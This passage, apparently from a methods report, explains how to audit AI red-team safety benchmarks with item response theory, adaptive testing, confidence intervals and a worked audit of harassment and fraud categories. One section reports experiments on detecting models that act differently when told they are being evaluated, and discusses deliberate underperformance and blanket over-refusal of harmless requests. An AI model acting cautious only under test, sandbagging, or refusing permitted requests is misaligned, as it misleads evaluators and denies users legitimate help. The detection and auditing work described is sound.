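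Estimates near the top also depend on very few verdicts. On the same simplified scale, a second failure in 1,000 would lower the best model by about 0.7 units. Spagliardi and colleagues counted any response below the judge's highest safety grade as unsafe, so a single grade just below the highest would be enough to cause this drop. Their result is good evidence that a set can still reveal differences between models when nearly every model scores above 95%, but much weaker evidence about the exact positions of the top models.

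### Choosing the next probe

Once the probes have fitted values, an evaluator can use computerized adaptive testing to choose them one at a time. The computer starts with a rough estimate of θ, sends the probe that is most informative at that level, and updates the estimate from the result. A pass usually leads to a harder probe and a failure to an easier one. All the probes exist beforehand, unlike in adaptive red-teaming, where the attacker writes new ones in response to the target.

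Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated the probes on some of the models and tested the method on ten others. The table gives the number of adaptively chosen probes needed for a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen probes.

| Benchmark | Probes in full | Adaptive probes needed | Correlation with that many random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
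| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic's red-team set | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The gains were largest where a few probes had much higher discrimination than the rest. On HarmBench, random probes did just as well, and on SafetyBench they did better. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets, which are less closely matched to each model but easier to reuse. They recommend IRT for benchmarks that evaluators will run on many models, since calibration would be hard to justify for a single use.

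In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected one response from each of up to 192 models to each probe in eight benchmarks. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, estimates of the full scores from about ten adaptively chosen probes had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. By 50 probes, random choice did as well as adaptive choice or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The two studies' results differ on HarmBench at around ten probes partly because the smaller study measured the order of the models and the larger one measured the error in their scores.

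A short test can rank models correctly without giving useful results for particular categories. AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 fine-grained risk categories, and six probes can cover at most six of them. An adaptive test also favours probes with high discrimination whatever their subject, so an evaluator who wants category results has to set a quota for each category. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge, a shorter test shows only that fewer probes can give the same result, which may not predict safety in deployment.

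### What the benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked whether the eight benchmarks measure the same thing. They estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of underlying traits, called factors, that would explain the correlations between benchmarks. This analysis used the 134 models with a valid verdict on every probe. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

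The first factor matters most for interpreting a low ASR. Estimates from HarmBench and from SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at between −0.67 and −0.77, with estimates from OR-Bench-Hard, the harder set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too. The squared correlations suggest that performance on either kind of request accounts for roughly half the variation in performance on the other.

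So models differ on HarmBench partly in how readily they refuse anything that looks suspicious. This pattern holds across 134 models but may not hold for a particular one. A developer can improve both kinds of behaviour together, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. But a high θ from harmful probes alone can't rule out blanket refusal, because refusing everything also raises θ.

Suppose a harassment set includes a harmless question and the judge counts any answer as a failure. The strictest models will refuse it and pass, while more permissive ones will answer and fail. If θ largely reflects refusal strictness, the IRT fit will give this question a high discrimination (a), and an adaptive test will choose it early. A high a is therefore not evidence that a probe is valid.

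The other two factors are less certain. The contextual harm factor is defined by AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a test of health-related requests, which are the study's only benchmarks scored by matching strings in the response. Their correlation of 0.58 could come partly from this shared scoring method. A separate analysis of the individual probes favoured two factors on one statistical criterion and showed only modest gains from adding more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the existence of at least two traits as a firm conclusion, and describe their factor labels as unvalidated summaries.

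Averaging such benchmarks can cancel out what the average is supposed to measure. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, 25 adaptive probes recovered the resulting order of models at 0.79. Reversing the scale of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three scored strictness in the same direction, raised this to 0.96. The reversed average is more consistent, but it measures strictness, which isn't the same as safety.

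### Answers that don't fit the pattern

The fitted probabilities also make it possible to check whether a model's results are plausible as a whole. Psychometricians call this person fit, and *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists its uses in human testing, which include detecting fraud in educational tests and careless answers in surveys. One of the most popular statistics is l_z. It takes the log-likelihood of the observed answers, which is the logarithm of their probability at the estimated θ, and compares it with the value expected at that θ:

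l_z = (observed log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

Suppose ten probes have a = 2, five of them easy (b = −1) and five hard (b = 1). Model A passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. Model B does the opposite. Both have an ASR of 50% and an estimated θ of 0, but l_z is about +1.2 for A and −8.6 for B. A large negative value means the pattern is very unlikely for a model of that robustness.

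Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether this could catch models that change their behaviour for a test. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction applied to each of 196 HarmBench probes. In others, it applied only to the model's weakest harm category or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They flagged any run whose l_z fell below −0.87, the level that 10% of ordinary models fall below.

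| Extra caution applied to | Runs flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| The weakest harm category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Probes with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every probe | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that is extra cautious on every probe mostly looks like a more robust model, so its pattern of answers stays plausible. A second check caught most of these runs by comparing the robustness estimate θ from a 40-probe test with an earlier estimate for the same model. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

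The result for the weakest category is the most relevant to category scores. A model that is careful only on, say, fraud probes will pass hard ones there while failing easier ones elsewhere, and l_z will detect the mismatch. But honestly training the model to handle fraud requests better would produce much the same pattern. The statistic can therefore show that a category is out of line with the others, but it can't identify the cause.

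The check would also raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 models behaved this way and the check caught 90% of them, it would flag 18 of those and about 98 ordinary models, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. The cutoff also needs to be calibrated on real models. If l_z followed the standard normal distribution, the cutoff that flags 10% of ordinary models would be −1.28, not −0.87. *Simplicity Above Elegance* explains that the standard normal distribution is the wrong reference when θ is itself an estimate.

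A model that deliberately underperformed on a skill test could produce a similar pattern if it failed easy tasks and solved harder ones. If it failed the hardest tasks first, it would look like an ordinary weaker model, and l_z would probably miss it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only extra caution, in models that were following instructions.

### Looking for wrong labels

A further use of the fitted curves is to find test questions whose official answer is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions. These came from seven benchmarks with fixed answer keys, some of them factual and some asking which of several responses is best. They used a four-parameter version of the formula:

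P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for instance by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong model does. Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice for each question, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the curve fits better with the ceiling at 0, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

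This happened for 874 questions. Of the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled, excluding questions with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 checked the labels by reading other models' arguments for and against each one, so the 95% figure depends partly on strong models agreeing with each other. Land and Bikel also found false alarms in GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test. Weak models guessed at random on some of its questions, while stronger ones converged on the same tempting wrong answer.

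Red-team sets have no answer key of this kind, but a similar check could help with validity. If the models that are otherwise most robust fail a probe and weaker ones pass it, the probe may be a harmless request that careful models are right to answer. This works only if θ measures good judgment about harm. If it mostly measures strictness, the strictest models will pass the faulty probe and the check will miss it. Land and Bikel present their list as a queue for people to review, and a red-team evaluator should treat a list of flagged probes the same way.

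### Probes that every model passes

IRT is least useful for the probes that make a low category score hardest to interpret, which are those that every model passes. For these probes, a lower difficulty b always fits the data at least as well, so the estimate of b goes to minus infinity. Analysts therefore drop them before fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 probes, including a few that models had left unanswered. Land and Bikel removed 8% of their questions because all the generative models gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety questions.

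The fit doesn't distinguish a blunt request that all the models refuse from a harmless question that they all answer, and neither does a z-score of 0. If the table also includes a helpful-only model as a control, and that model complies with the blunt request, the probe has a finite difficulty and can be included in the analysis again.

Judge errors pass into the estimates as well. Writing TPR and FPR for the judge's true and false positive rates, as before, the chance that it records a pass is

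P(recorded as safe) = (1 − TPR) + (TPR − FPR) × P(safe)

This is the four-parameter curve with a floor of 1 − TPR and a ceiling of 1 − FPR. The judge that caught only 6% of the civil but frightening letters would create a floor of 94%. A two-parameter fit has no floor, so it would make the probes look very easy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor improved the fit on only one of their benchmarks, HarmBench, and suggest that a lenient judge is the reason.

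Repeated testing shows how much noise the judge can add. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the verdicts changed on a median of 2.8% of probes in a benchmark scored by a classifier, and on 25% in one scored by similarity to reference answers.

### How many models a fit needs

A red-team study has tens or hundreds of AI models, whereas a school test may have thousands of candidates. With so few models, some probes will by chance split them perfectly, with every model above a certain robustness θ passing and every model below it failing. The best-fitting discrimination a is then infinite, and the analyst may think the probe is excellent when the split was due to chance.

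Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench probes in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, and those from HarmBench kept 38%. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme values towards ordinary ones, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Both studies of safety benchmarks used priors. An evaluator who fits a smaller table without them should distrust the list of "best" probes.

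In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in a and b shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Running one model repeatedly can make its results less noisy but doesn't add another respondent. Closely related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Land and Bikel left out models whose answers nearly duplicated another's, but still warn that shared training data makes the effective number of models smaller than 114. When they reduced their panel, the precision of the top 100 flagged questions stayed at 97% with 57 models, then fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

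The estimates also depend on which models are in the table. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that difficulty and discrimination are not intrinsic properties of a probe. If developers train new models on a published probe, its old difficulty estimate will be too high for those models, and they will appear more robust than they are. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends keeping a bank of calibrated probes that evaluators can draw on for different purposes, but evaluators would need to recalibrate it as models change.

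### Fitting one category at a time

A single θ for a whole test suite can hide a weakness in one category. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model's performance often varies between areas such as violence, self-harm and deception, and an earlier analysis found that several abilities predicted HarmBench results better than one. Fitting each category separately would address this, but it takes more data than most categories have.

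An evaluator who wants a standard error of 0.3 for the target's robustness to harassment requests needs total information of about 11. A probe with a = 1 provides at most 0.25, so the category would need about 45 such probes, all with difficulty equal to the target's robustness. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts for five areas of harm, and HarmBench has 21 for harassment and bullying. Even if every difficulty matched, 20 probes with a = 1 would leave a standard error of about 0.45, nearly half the standard deviation between models.

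The probes in a category would also have to measure the same trait. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, separately, using results for more than 6,500 model entries. One underlying dimension accounted for 64% of the variation between questions in high school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra. Of the 100 algebra questions, 46 had no discrimination. A harassment category that mixes insults, threats and stalking could have the same problem, and an evaluator should check for it before reporting a single θ.

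θ values from separate fits aren't comparable across categories, because each θ, like a z-score, is relative to the models in the table. To estimate the share of real fraud requests the target would comply with, the evaluator could calibrate a representative sample of those requests and average 1 − P over the sample.

All of this requires the verdict for each model on each probe, which a published category rate doesn't provide. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes such data as rare. Its public repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but results for individual questions are optional. Spagliardi and colleagues took the results for four of their six benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page has HELM's results for 81 models on that benchmark's 100 prompts. It marks the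 set as saturated, so a fit to it alone would reveal little about how the strongest models differ.

Pooling results from several sources is risky because differences in evaluation software can look like differences in ability. Batzner and colleagues cite a Llama model reported to score 63.7 on MMLU in one place and 48.8 in another because the two evaluations used different software.

A developer with private probes could publish the table of verdicts for its own and other companies' models, with an ID number in place of each prompt. Outsiders could then estimate the difficulty of the probes in each category without seeing any harmful text, but they could not check whether the probes were valid.

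## Auditing one category step by step

An auditor with a category's probes, the target's responses and the judge's verdicts can often find out why the score is low or high. The checks are simple and mostly involve reading. They work best when the auditor examines the probes before the responses and the confidence interval last, because its width depends on how many probes remain after the other checks.

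Official guidance covers only part of auditing red-team results. *Best Practice* (2026), written by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and Japan, tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand, avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard, and compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. But it excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft US guide limited to automated benchmarks. An auditor of red-team results has to borrow from both and fill the gaps from research.

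In the imaginary table, which has 50 probes per category, the target failed on 1 harassment probe (2%) and 10 fraud probes (20%). The 95% confidence intervals are 0.4% to 10.5% for harassment and 11.2% to 33.0% for fraud. They don't overlap, so the target looks clearly weaker on fraud.

### Setting the rules before seeing results

Before opening the results, the auditor writes down the success criterion for the category, when two probes count as copies, and how to handle borderline probes and empty or garbled responses. The auditor also sets the failure rate below which the target counts as robust, say 10%.

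These rules have to come first because a small category leaves a lot of room for choice. The audit of the harassment category will end with one failure in eight probes, a rate of 12.5%. An auditor who looks hard enough can find an ambiguity in almost any probe, and dropping the failed one for that reason would lower the rate to 0%.

Reading only the failures causes a subtler bias. Suppose 15 of the fraud probes are harmless questions, and 8 of the 10 failures came from them. An auditor who inspects only the failures will drop those 8 probes and report 2 failures in 42, or 4.8%. The other 7 harmless questions still count as passes. Dropping all 15 harmless questions gives 2 in 35, or 5.7%. The gap is small here, but the bias always makes the target look safer. The same bias occurs on a larger scale when a developer audits only the categories with bad scores.

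*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to treat refused, malformed and filtered responses, because researchers can easily adjust this later to get a better result. It also recommends that they disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, covers whether test developers published their criteria for including and excluding tasks before building the test.

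Some rules will turn out to be unworkable once the auditor has read the probes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, registered its hypotheses and scoring rubrics before collecting data. It then published a log of every change, including a switch to a different main statistical method. An auditor can do the same and report the score under both the old and new rules.

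### Reading the probes and merging copies

Two people now rate each probe against the written criterion, without seeing the responses. In the harassment category, they find that 30 of the 50 probes are hostile remarks that ask for nothing. In the fraud category, they find the 15 harmless questions, such as one about how to dispute a card payment.

Next, the auditor looks for copies. Similarity scores help with a long list, but with 20 probes left it is easier to check whether a single compliant answer would satisfy two of them. Thirteen of the remaining harassment probes are rewordings of one request for a threatening message to a neighbour. The auditor counts them as one probe, which leaves eight. The fraud category has no copies.

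| Stage | Harassment | 95% interval | Fraud | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 of 50 (2%) | 0.4% to 10.5% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| Valid probes only | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.9% to 23.6% | 2 of 35 (5.7%) | 1.6% to 18.6% |
| Copies merged | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 2.2% to 47.1% | 2 of 35 (5.7%) | 1.6% to 18.6% |

The order of the categories has reversed. Removing the invalid probes made the two rates nearly equal, and merging the copies then gave harassment the higher rate. This happened only because the target refused all 13 versions of the neighbour request and the auditor counted them as one refusal.

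Merging the copies is reasonable but not automatic. If threats to neighbours made up most of the harassment requests that users send, they would deserve more weight than the other seven. The evaluator would need usage data to justify that, because accidental rewordings aren't evidence of what users send. When the target fails on some copies and passes others, the auditor should give the merged probe the average of its copies' results. Picking one copy after seeing the verdicts would reintroduce the choice that the rules were meant to remove.

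### Checking the verdicts

With 43 probes left, two people can read all the remaining responses. In a larger category, they would read all the failures and a random sample of the passes. *What Counts as Attack Success* advises checking the judge against a small labelled sample, noting the annotators' expertise, and considering a second judge to see whether comparisons between models stay the same.

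The judge counted eight ordinary answers to harmless fraud questions as failures, so it may be treating any answer as a failure. The two remaining fraud failures therefore need a careful look. Suppose the readers confirm both of them, along with the harassment failure, and find no missed failures. In a set this small, a single correction would still have mattered, since one missed failure among the eight harassment probes would have doubled the harassment failure rate to 25%.

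Reading raw responses also catches software errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports two found this way. A faulty text-matching rule created a false gap of 48 percentage points in a measure of factual recall, and a missing formatting step produced a score of 0% on another measure. Both results looked like striking findings about the models until someone read the responses next to their scores.

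The auditor should also run each probe several times, since one response may be unrepresentative. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B under varied random settings. A single response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time. The paper recommends at least three responses per prompt. A majority vote helps establish whether a probe usually draws a safe or harmful answer, but it can hide risk, because a probe that draws a harmful answer 6 times in 20 still has a safe majority.

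### Running the control, the reference models and the look-alikes

As a positive control, the auditor sends the same probes to a model without safety training, using the same judge and settings. Suppose this model fails on all eight distinct harassment probes and on 34 of the 35 valid fraud probes. The probes can therefore reveal a weak model, and the judge can detect at least blatant failures.

The control's results are most useful when read probe by probe. The control would have failed on 20 of the original 50 harassment probes (40%), made up of the 13 copies and the 7 other valid probes. From that total alone, an auditor might have concluded that the category worked, although the other 30 probes could not have detected a failure.

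Kaur shows why an auditor needs a second rate besides the control's failure rate. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure makes an unsafe model fail, and q₀ the chance that it makes an acceptable model fail. When the target passes, the ratio (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) measures the evidence that it is safe. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a pass is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, it is only 1.5 times as likely, because acceptable models usually fail too. A positive control estimates q₁. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

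The auditor can use reference models to get a rough estimate of q₀, find bad probes, and check whether the remaining probes are saturated. If five well-regarded models all "fail" the question about card payments, the auditor has good reason to reread it. If the five models fail between 0 and 2 of the eight harassment probes and between 1 and 4 of the fraud probes, the target's results are ordinary, and the probes are not so easy that every model passes them all.

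The last check on the model itself uses harmless questions that resemble the probes. The auditor writes 20 for harassment, and the target answers 19, so blanket refusal is unlikely to explain its passes. For fraud, the 15 discarded questions can serve the same purpose, since they are harmless questions about payments and scams. If the judge counted every answer to them as a failure, the target answered 8 and refused 7, or nearly half (95% interval 25% to 70%). Its low failure rate on the valid fraud probes may partly reflect a tendency to refuse anything that mentions fraud.

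### Computing the interval

A confidence interval shows how far the true failure rate could plausibly be from the observed one, given the number of probes. The textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of probes. For one failure in 50 probes, this gives −1.9% to 5.9%, but a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

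Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated results from small test sets, where they knew the true rate. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

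(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when n is small, and keeps the interval between 0 and 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals were among the best for pass-or-fail data in small samples. Kaur prefers the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For one failure in eight, it runs from 0.3% to 52.7%, compared with 2.2% to 47.1% for Wilson. Either interval is acceptable, and the choice matters far less than the number of probes.

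The final intervals for harassment and fraud overlap almost completely, so the audit doesn't support ranking either category above the other. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts directly, is a more reliable check. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least as unlikely as the published one, 1 failure versus 10, would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. For the audited scores, the figure is 47%.

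Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian comparison for small samples, which gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other. If we assume at the start that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the audited counts give an 83% probability that the target is weaker on harassment. Much of that figure comes from the starting assumption, because eight harassment results are too few to outweigh it. Even if the target had passed all eight harassment probes, the same calculation would give a 50% probability that harassment was the weaker category.

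If the true rates were 12.5% and 5.7%, an evaluator would need about 280 distinct valid probes in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### What a clean result shows

When the target fails on none of n independent probes, the auditor can still calculate an upper bound. It is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

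upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent probes, no failures | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Real categories are often near the top of this table. The version of HarmBench that Stewart and colleagues audited has 67 cybercrime probes but only 25 for harassment and 22 for general harm. A model that passed every probe in a category could still have a failure rate of up to 11.3% for harassment or 4.4% for cybercrime.

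Most of the research from 2025 raises the same concern, that samples are too small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that safety datasets are too small for reliable comparisons between systems, and that researchers make this worse by choosing different subsets of them. It adds that even leading developers with large private test sets use the public ones to compare their results with academic work. Bowyer and colleagues point out that specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions per task, and that a large benchmark doesn't help if researchers report its results in small parts. Each part then needs its own interval, as a category score does.

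Kaur quantified the problem in 2026. A model that produces harm on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. Comparing two models is even harder. A one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. AdvBench would detect that difference about 23% of the time, and HarmBench about 19%.

All these bounds apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. But it is a good reason to describe a favourable result as "robust on these probes".

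### Copies and repeated attempts

The formulas above assume independent observations, and both copies and repeated attempts on the same probe violate that assumption. If an evaluator sends each of the eight harassment probes ten times, the 80 responses are not independent, because a target that refuses a probe once is likely to refuse it again.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect. For groups of m related observations with a correlation of ρ within each group:

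effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between attempts on the same probe is 0.5, the 80 responses are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. If it is 1, so that every attempt on a probe gives the same result, they are equivalent to 8. Merging the 13 copies into one probe amounts to assuming a correlation of 1 between them. If that correlation were 0.5, the copies would be equivalent to nearly two probes, which would hardly change the result.

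Kaur treats this figure as a rough guide and advises against using it in an exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each group of probes have its own failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues support her recommendation with simulations of grouped questions. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian version of that model gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The standard correction for grouped data failed on small sets.

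According to Kaur, Anthropic's Claude 2 model card reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

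Conversations with a human attacker need even more care. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert, each based on the last reply, as one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

### Comparing many categories

A table with many categories will produce some large gaps by chance. If no real differences existed and an evaluator ran 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ten categories allow 45 pairwise comparisons. These are not independent, since each category appears in nine of them, but the risk remains high. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that uncorrected comparisons increase false discoveries and can make rankings unstable.

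Holm's correction is a common remedy. The evaluator sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce each gap, from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. The evaluator raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The number of comparisons must include those the evaluator made but didn't publish. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, applies the correction to all 36 pairs among nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

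The published gap between harassment and fraud had a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence if the evaluator planned that comparison in advance. If the evaluator chose those two from the ten categories because they had the lowest and highest scores, the p-value corrected for all 45 possible pairs is about 0.36 (0.008 × 45). So the original ranking may have been weak evidence even before anyone read the probes.

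### Choosing a verdict

The auditor can now compare the results with the 10% limit set at the start.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Robust on these probes | The probes are valid and distinct, the control fails on most of them, a check of the passes finds few missed failures, the target answers the look-alikes, and the upper bound is below the limit. |
| Weak probes | Raters reject most of the probes, few distinct requests remain, or the control passes too. |
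| Weak model | People confirm the failures on valid probes, and the lower end of the interval is above the limit. |
| Cannot tell | The probes work, but the interval includes the limit or the other checks conflict. |

Based on the published scores, the target would have been rated a "weak model" on fraud, since the whole interval of 11.2% to 33.0% is above the 10% limit. After the audit, the fraud verdict is "cannot tell". The 35 valid probes work, but the interval of 1.6% to 18.6% includes the limit. Even if the interval were narrower, the refusals of harmless questions would count against a verdict of "robust".

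The harassment verdict is "weak probes" because 42 of the 50 probes added no evidence. This verdict is about the test, so the model could still be robust or weak. To claim a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 29 distinct valid probes with no failures, or 46 with one failure.

A 10% limit would be far too high for some harms. If one answer could help someone make a weapon, a single confirmed failure may be enough for a verdict of "weak model", whatever the interval. For such categories, the auditor should base the rule on severity and write it down in advance, like the other rules.

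### What a category report should disclose

A reader can repeat the audit only if the report includes the necessary data, and few do. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, which a reader needs to calculate an interval. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, describes how common ways of analysing benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

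Several groups have published lists of what to report. ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, gives general advice for evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The other lists in the table are specific to red-teaming.

| Disclosure | Recommended by |
|---|---|
| A definition of what counts as a failure | Chouldechova and colleagues, *What Counts as Attack Success*, ISED |
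| Evidence that the probes fit that definition | Chouldechova and colleagues, Stanford AIMS Lab |
| Attempts per probe, and how they combine into a score | Kaur, Stanford AIMS Lab |
| Exact counts of failures and independent trials | Kaur |
| The judge's prompt and version | *What Counts as Attack Success*, ISED |
| The judge's accuracy for each target and attack method | Chouldechova and colleagues, Stanford AIMS Lab |
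| The failure rate of a positive control | Kaur |
| A confidence interval or bound | Kaur, Stanford AIMS Lab, ISED |
| The evaluator's conflicts of interest | ISED |

The lists omit different things. Kaur's template is the most detailed on statistics, with 22 fields for each category, but it has none for the judge's errors, and a positive control reveals only some of those. The other lists cover the judge and the probes more fully but don't include a control. Stanford AIMS Lab wants harmless items in every red-team test, but its reporting rules don't cover the results on them. A category report should give the refusal rate on harmless look-alikes next to the ASR, along with the number of probes the evaluator dropped, the rule for dropping them, and the score before they were dropped.

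A checklist should also show which items are missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, gives a model report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. The same scheme would work for red-team categories if readers look at the grade for each criterion, because a report could earn nearly full marks while omitting the number of valid probes, without which its red-team score can't be interpreted.

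The most useful addition would be the numbered table of verdicts described earlier, with extra columns for the raters' validity verdicts, each probe's group of copies, every attempt on the target, and the control's results. Readers could then recalculate every figure in the worked example, try a stricter rule for borderline probes, or merge the copies differently.

Checking the raters and the judge would still require the probes and responses. ISED advises against publishing test sets and adversarial techniques that could help people misuse a model, and suggests publishing descriptions and invented examples instead. It recommends sharing sensitive results securely with developers and with government bodies that work on AI safety. A government institute could then read a sample of the probes and responses and publish its own validity ratings and verdicts next to the developer's.
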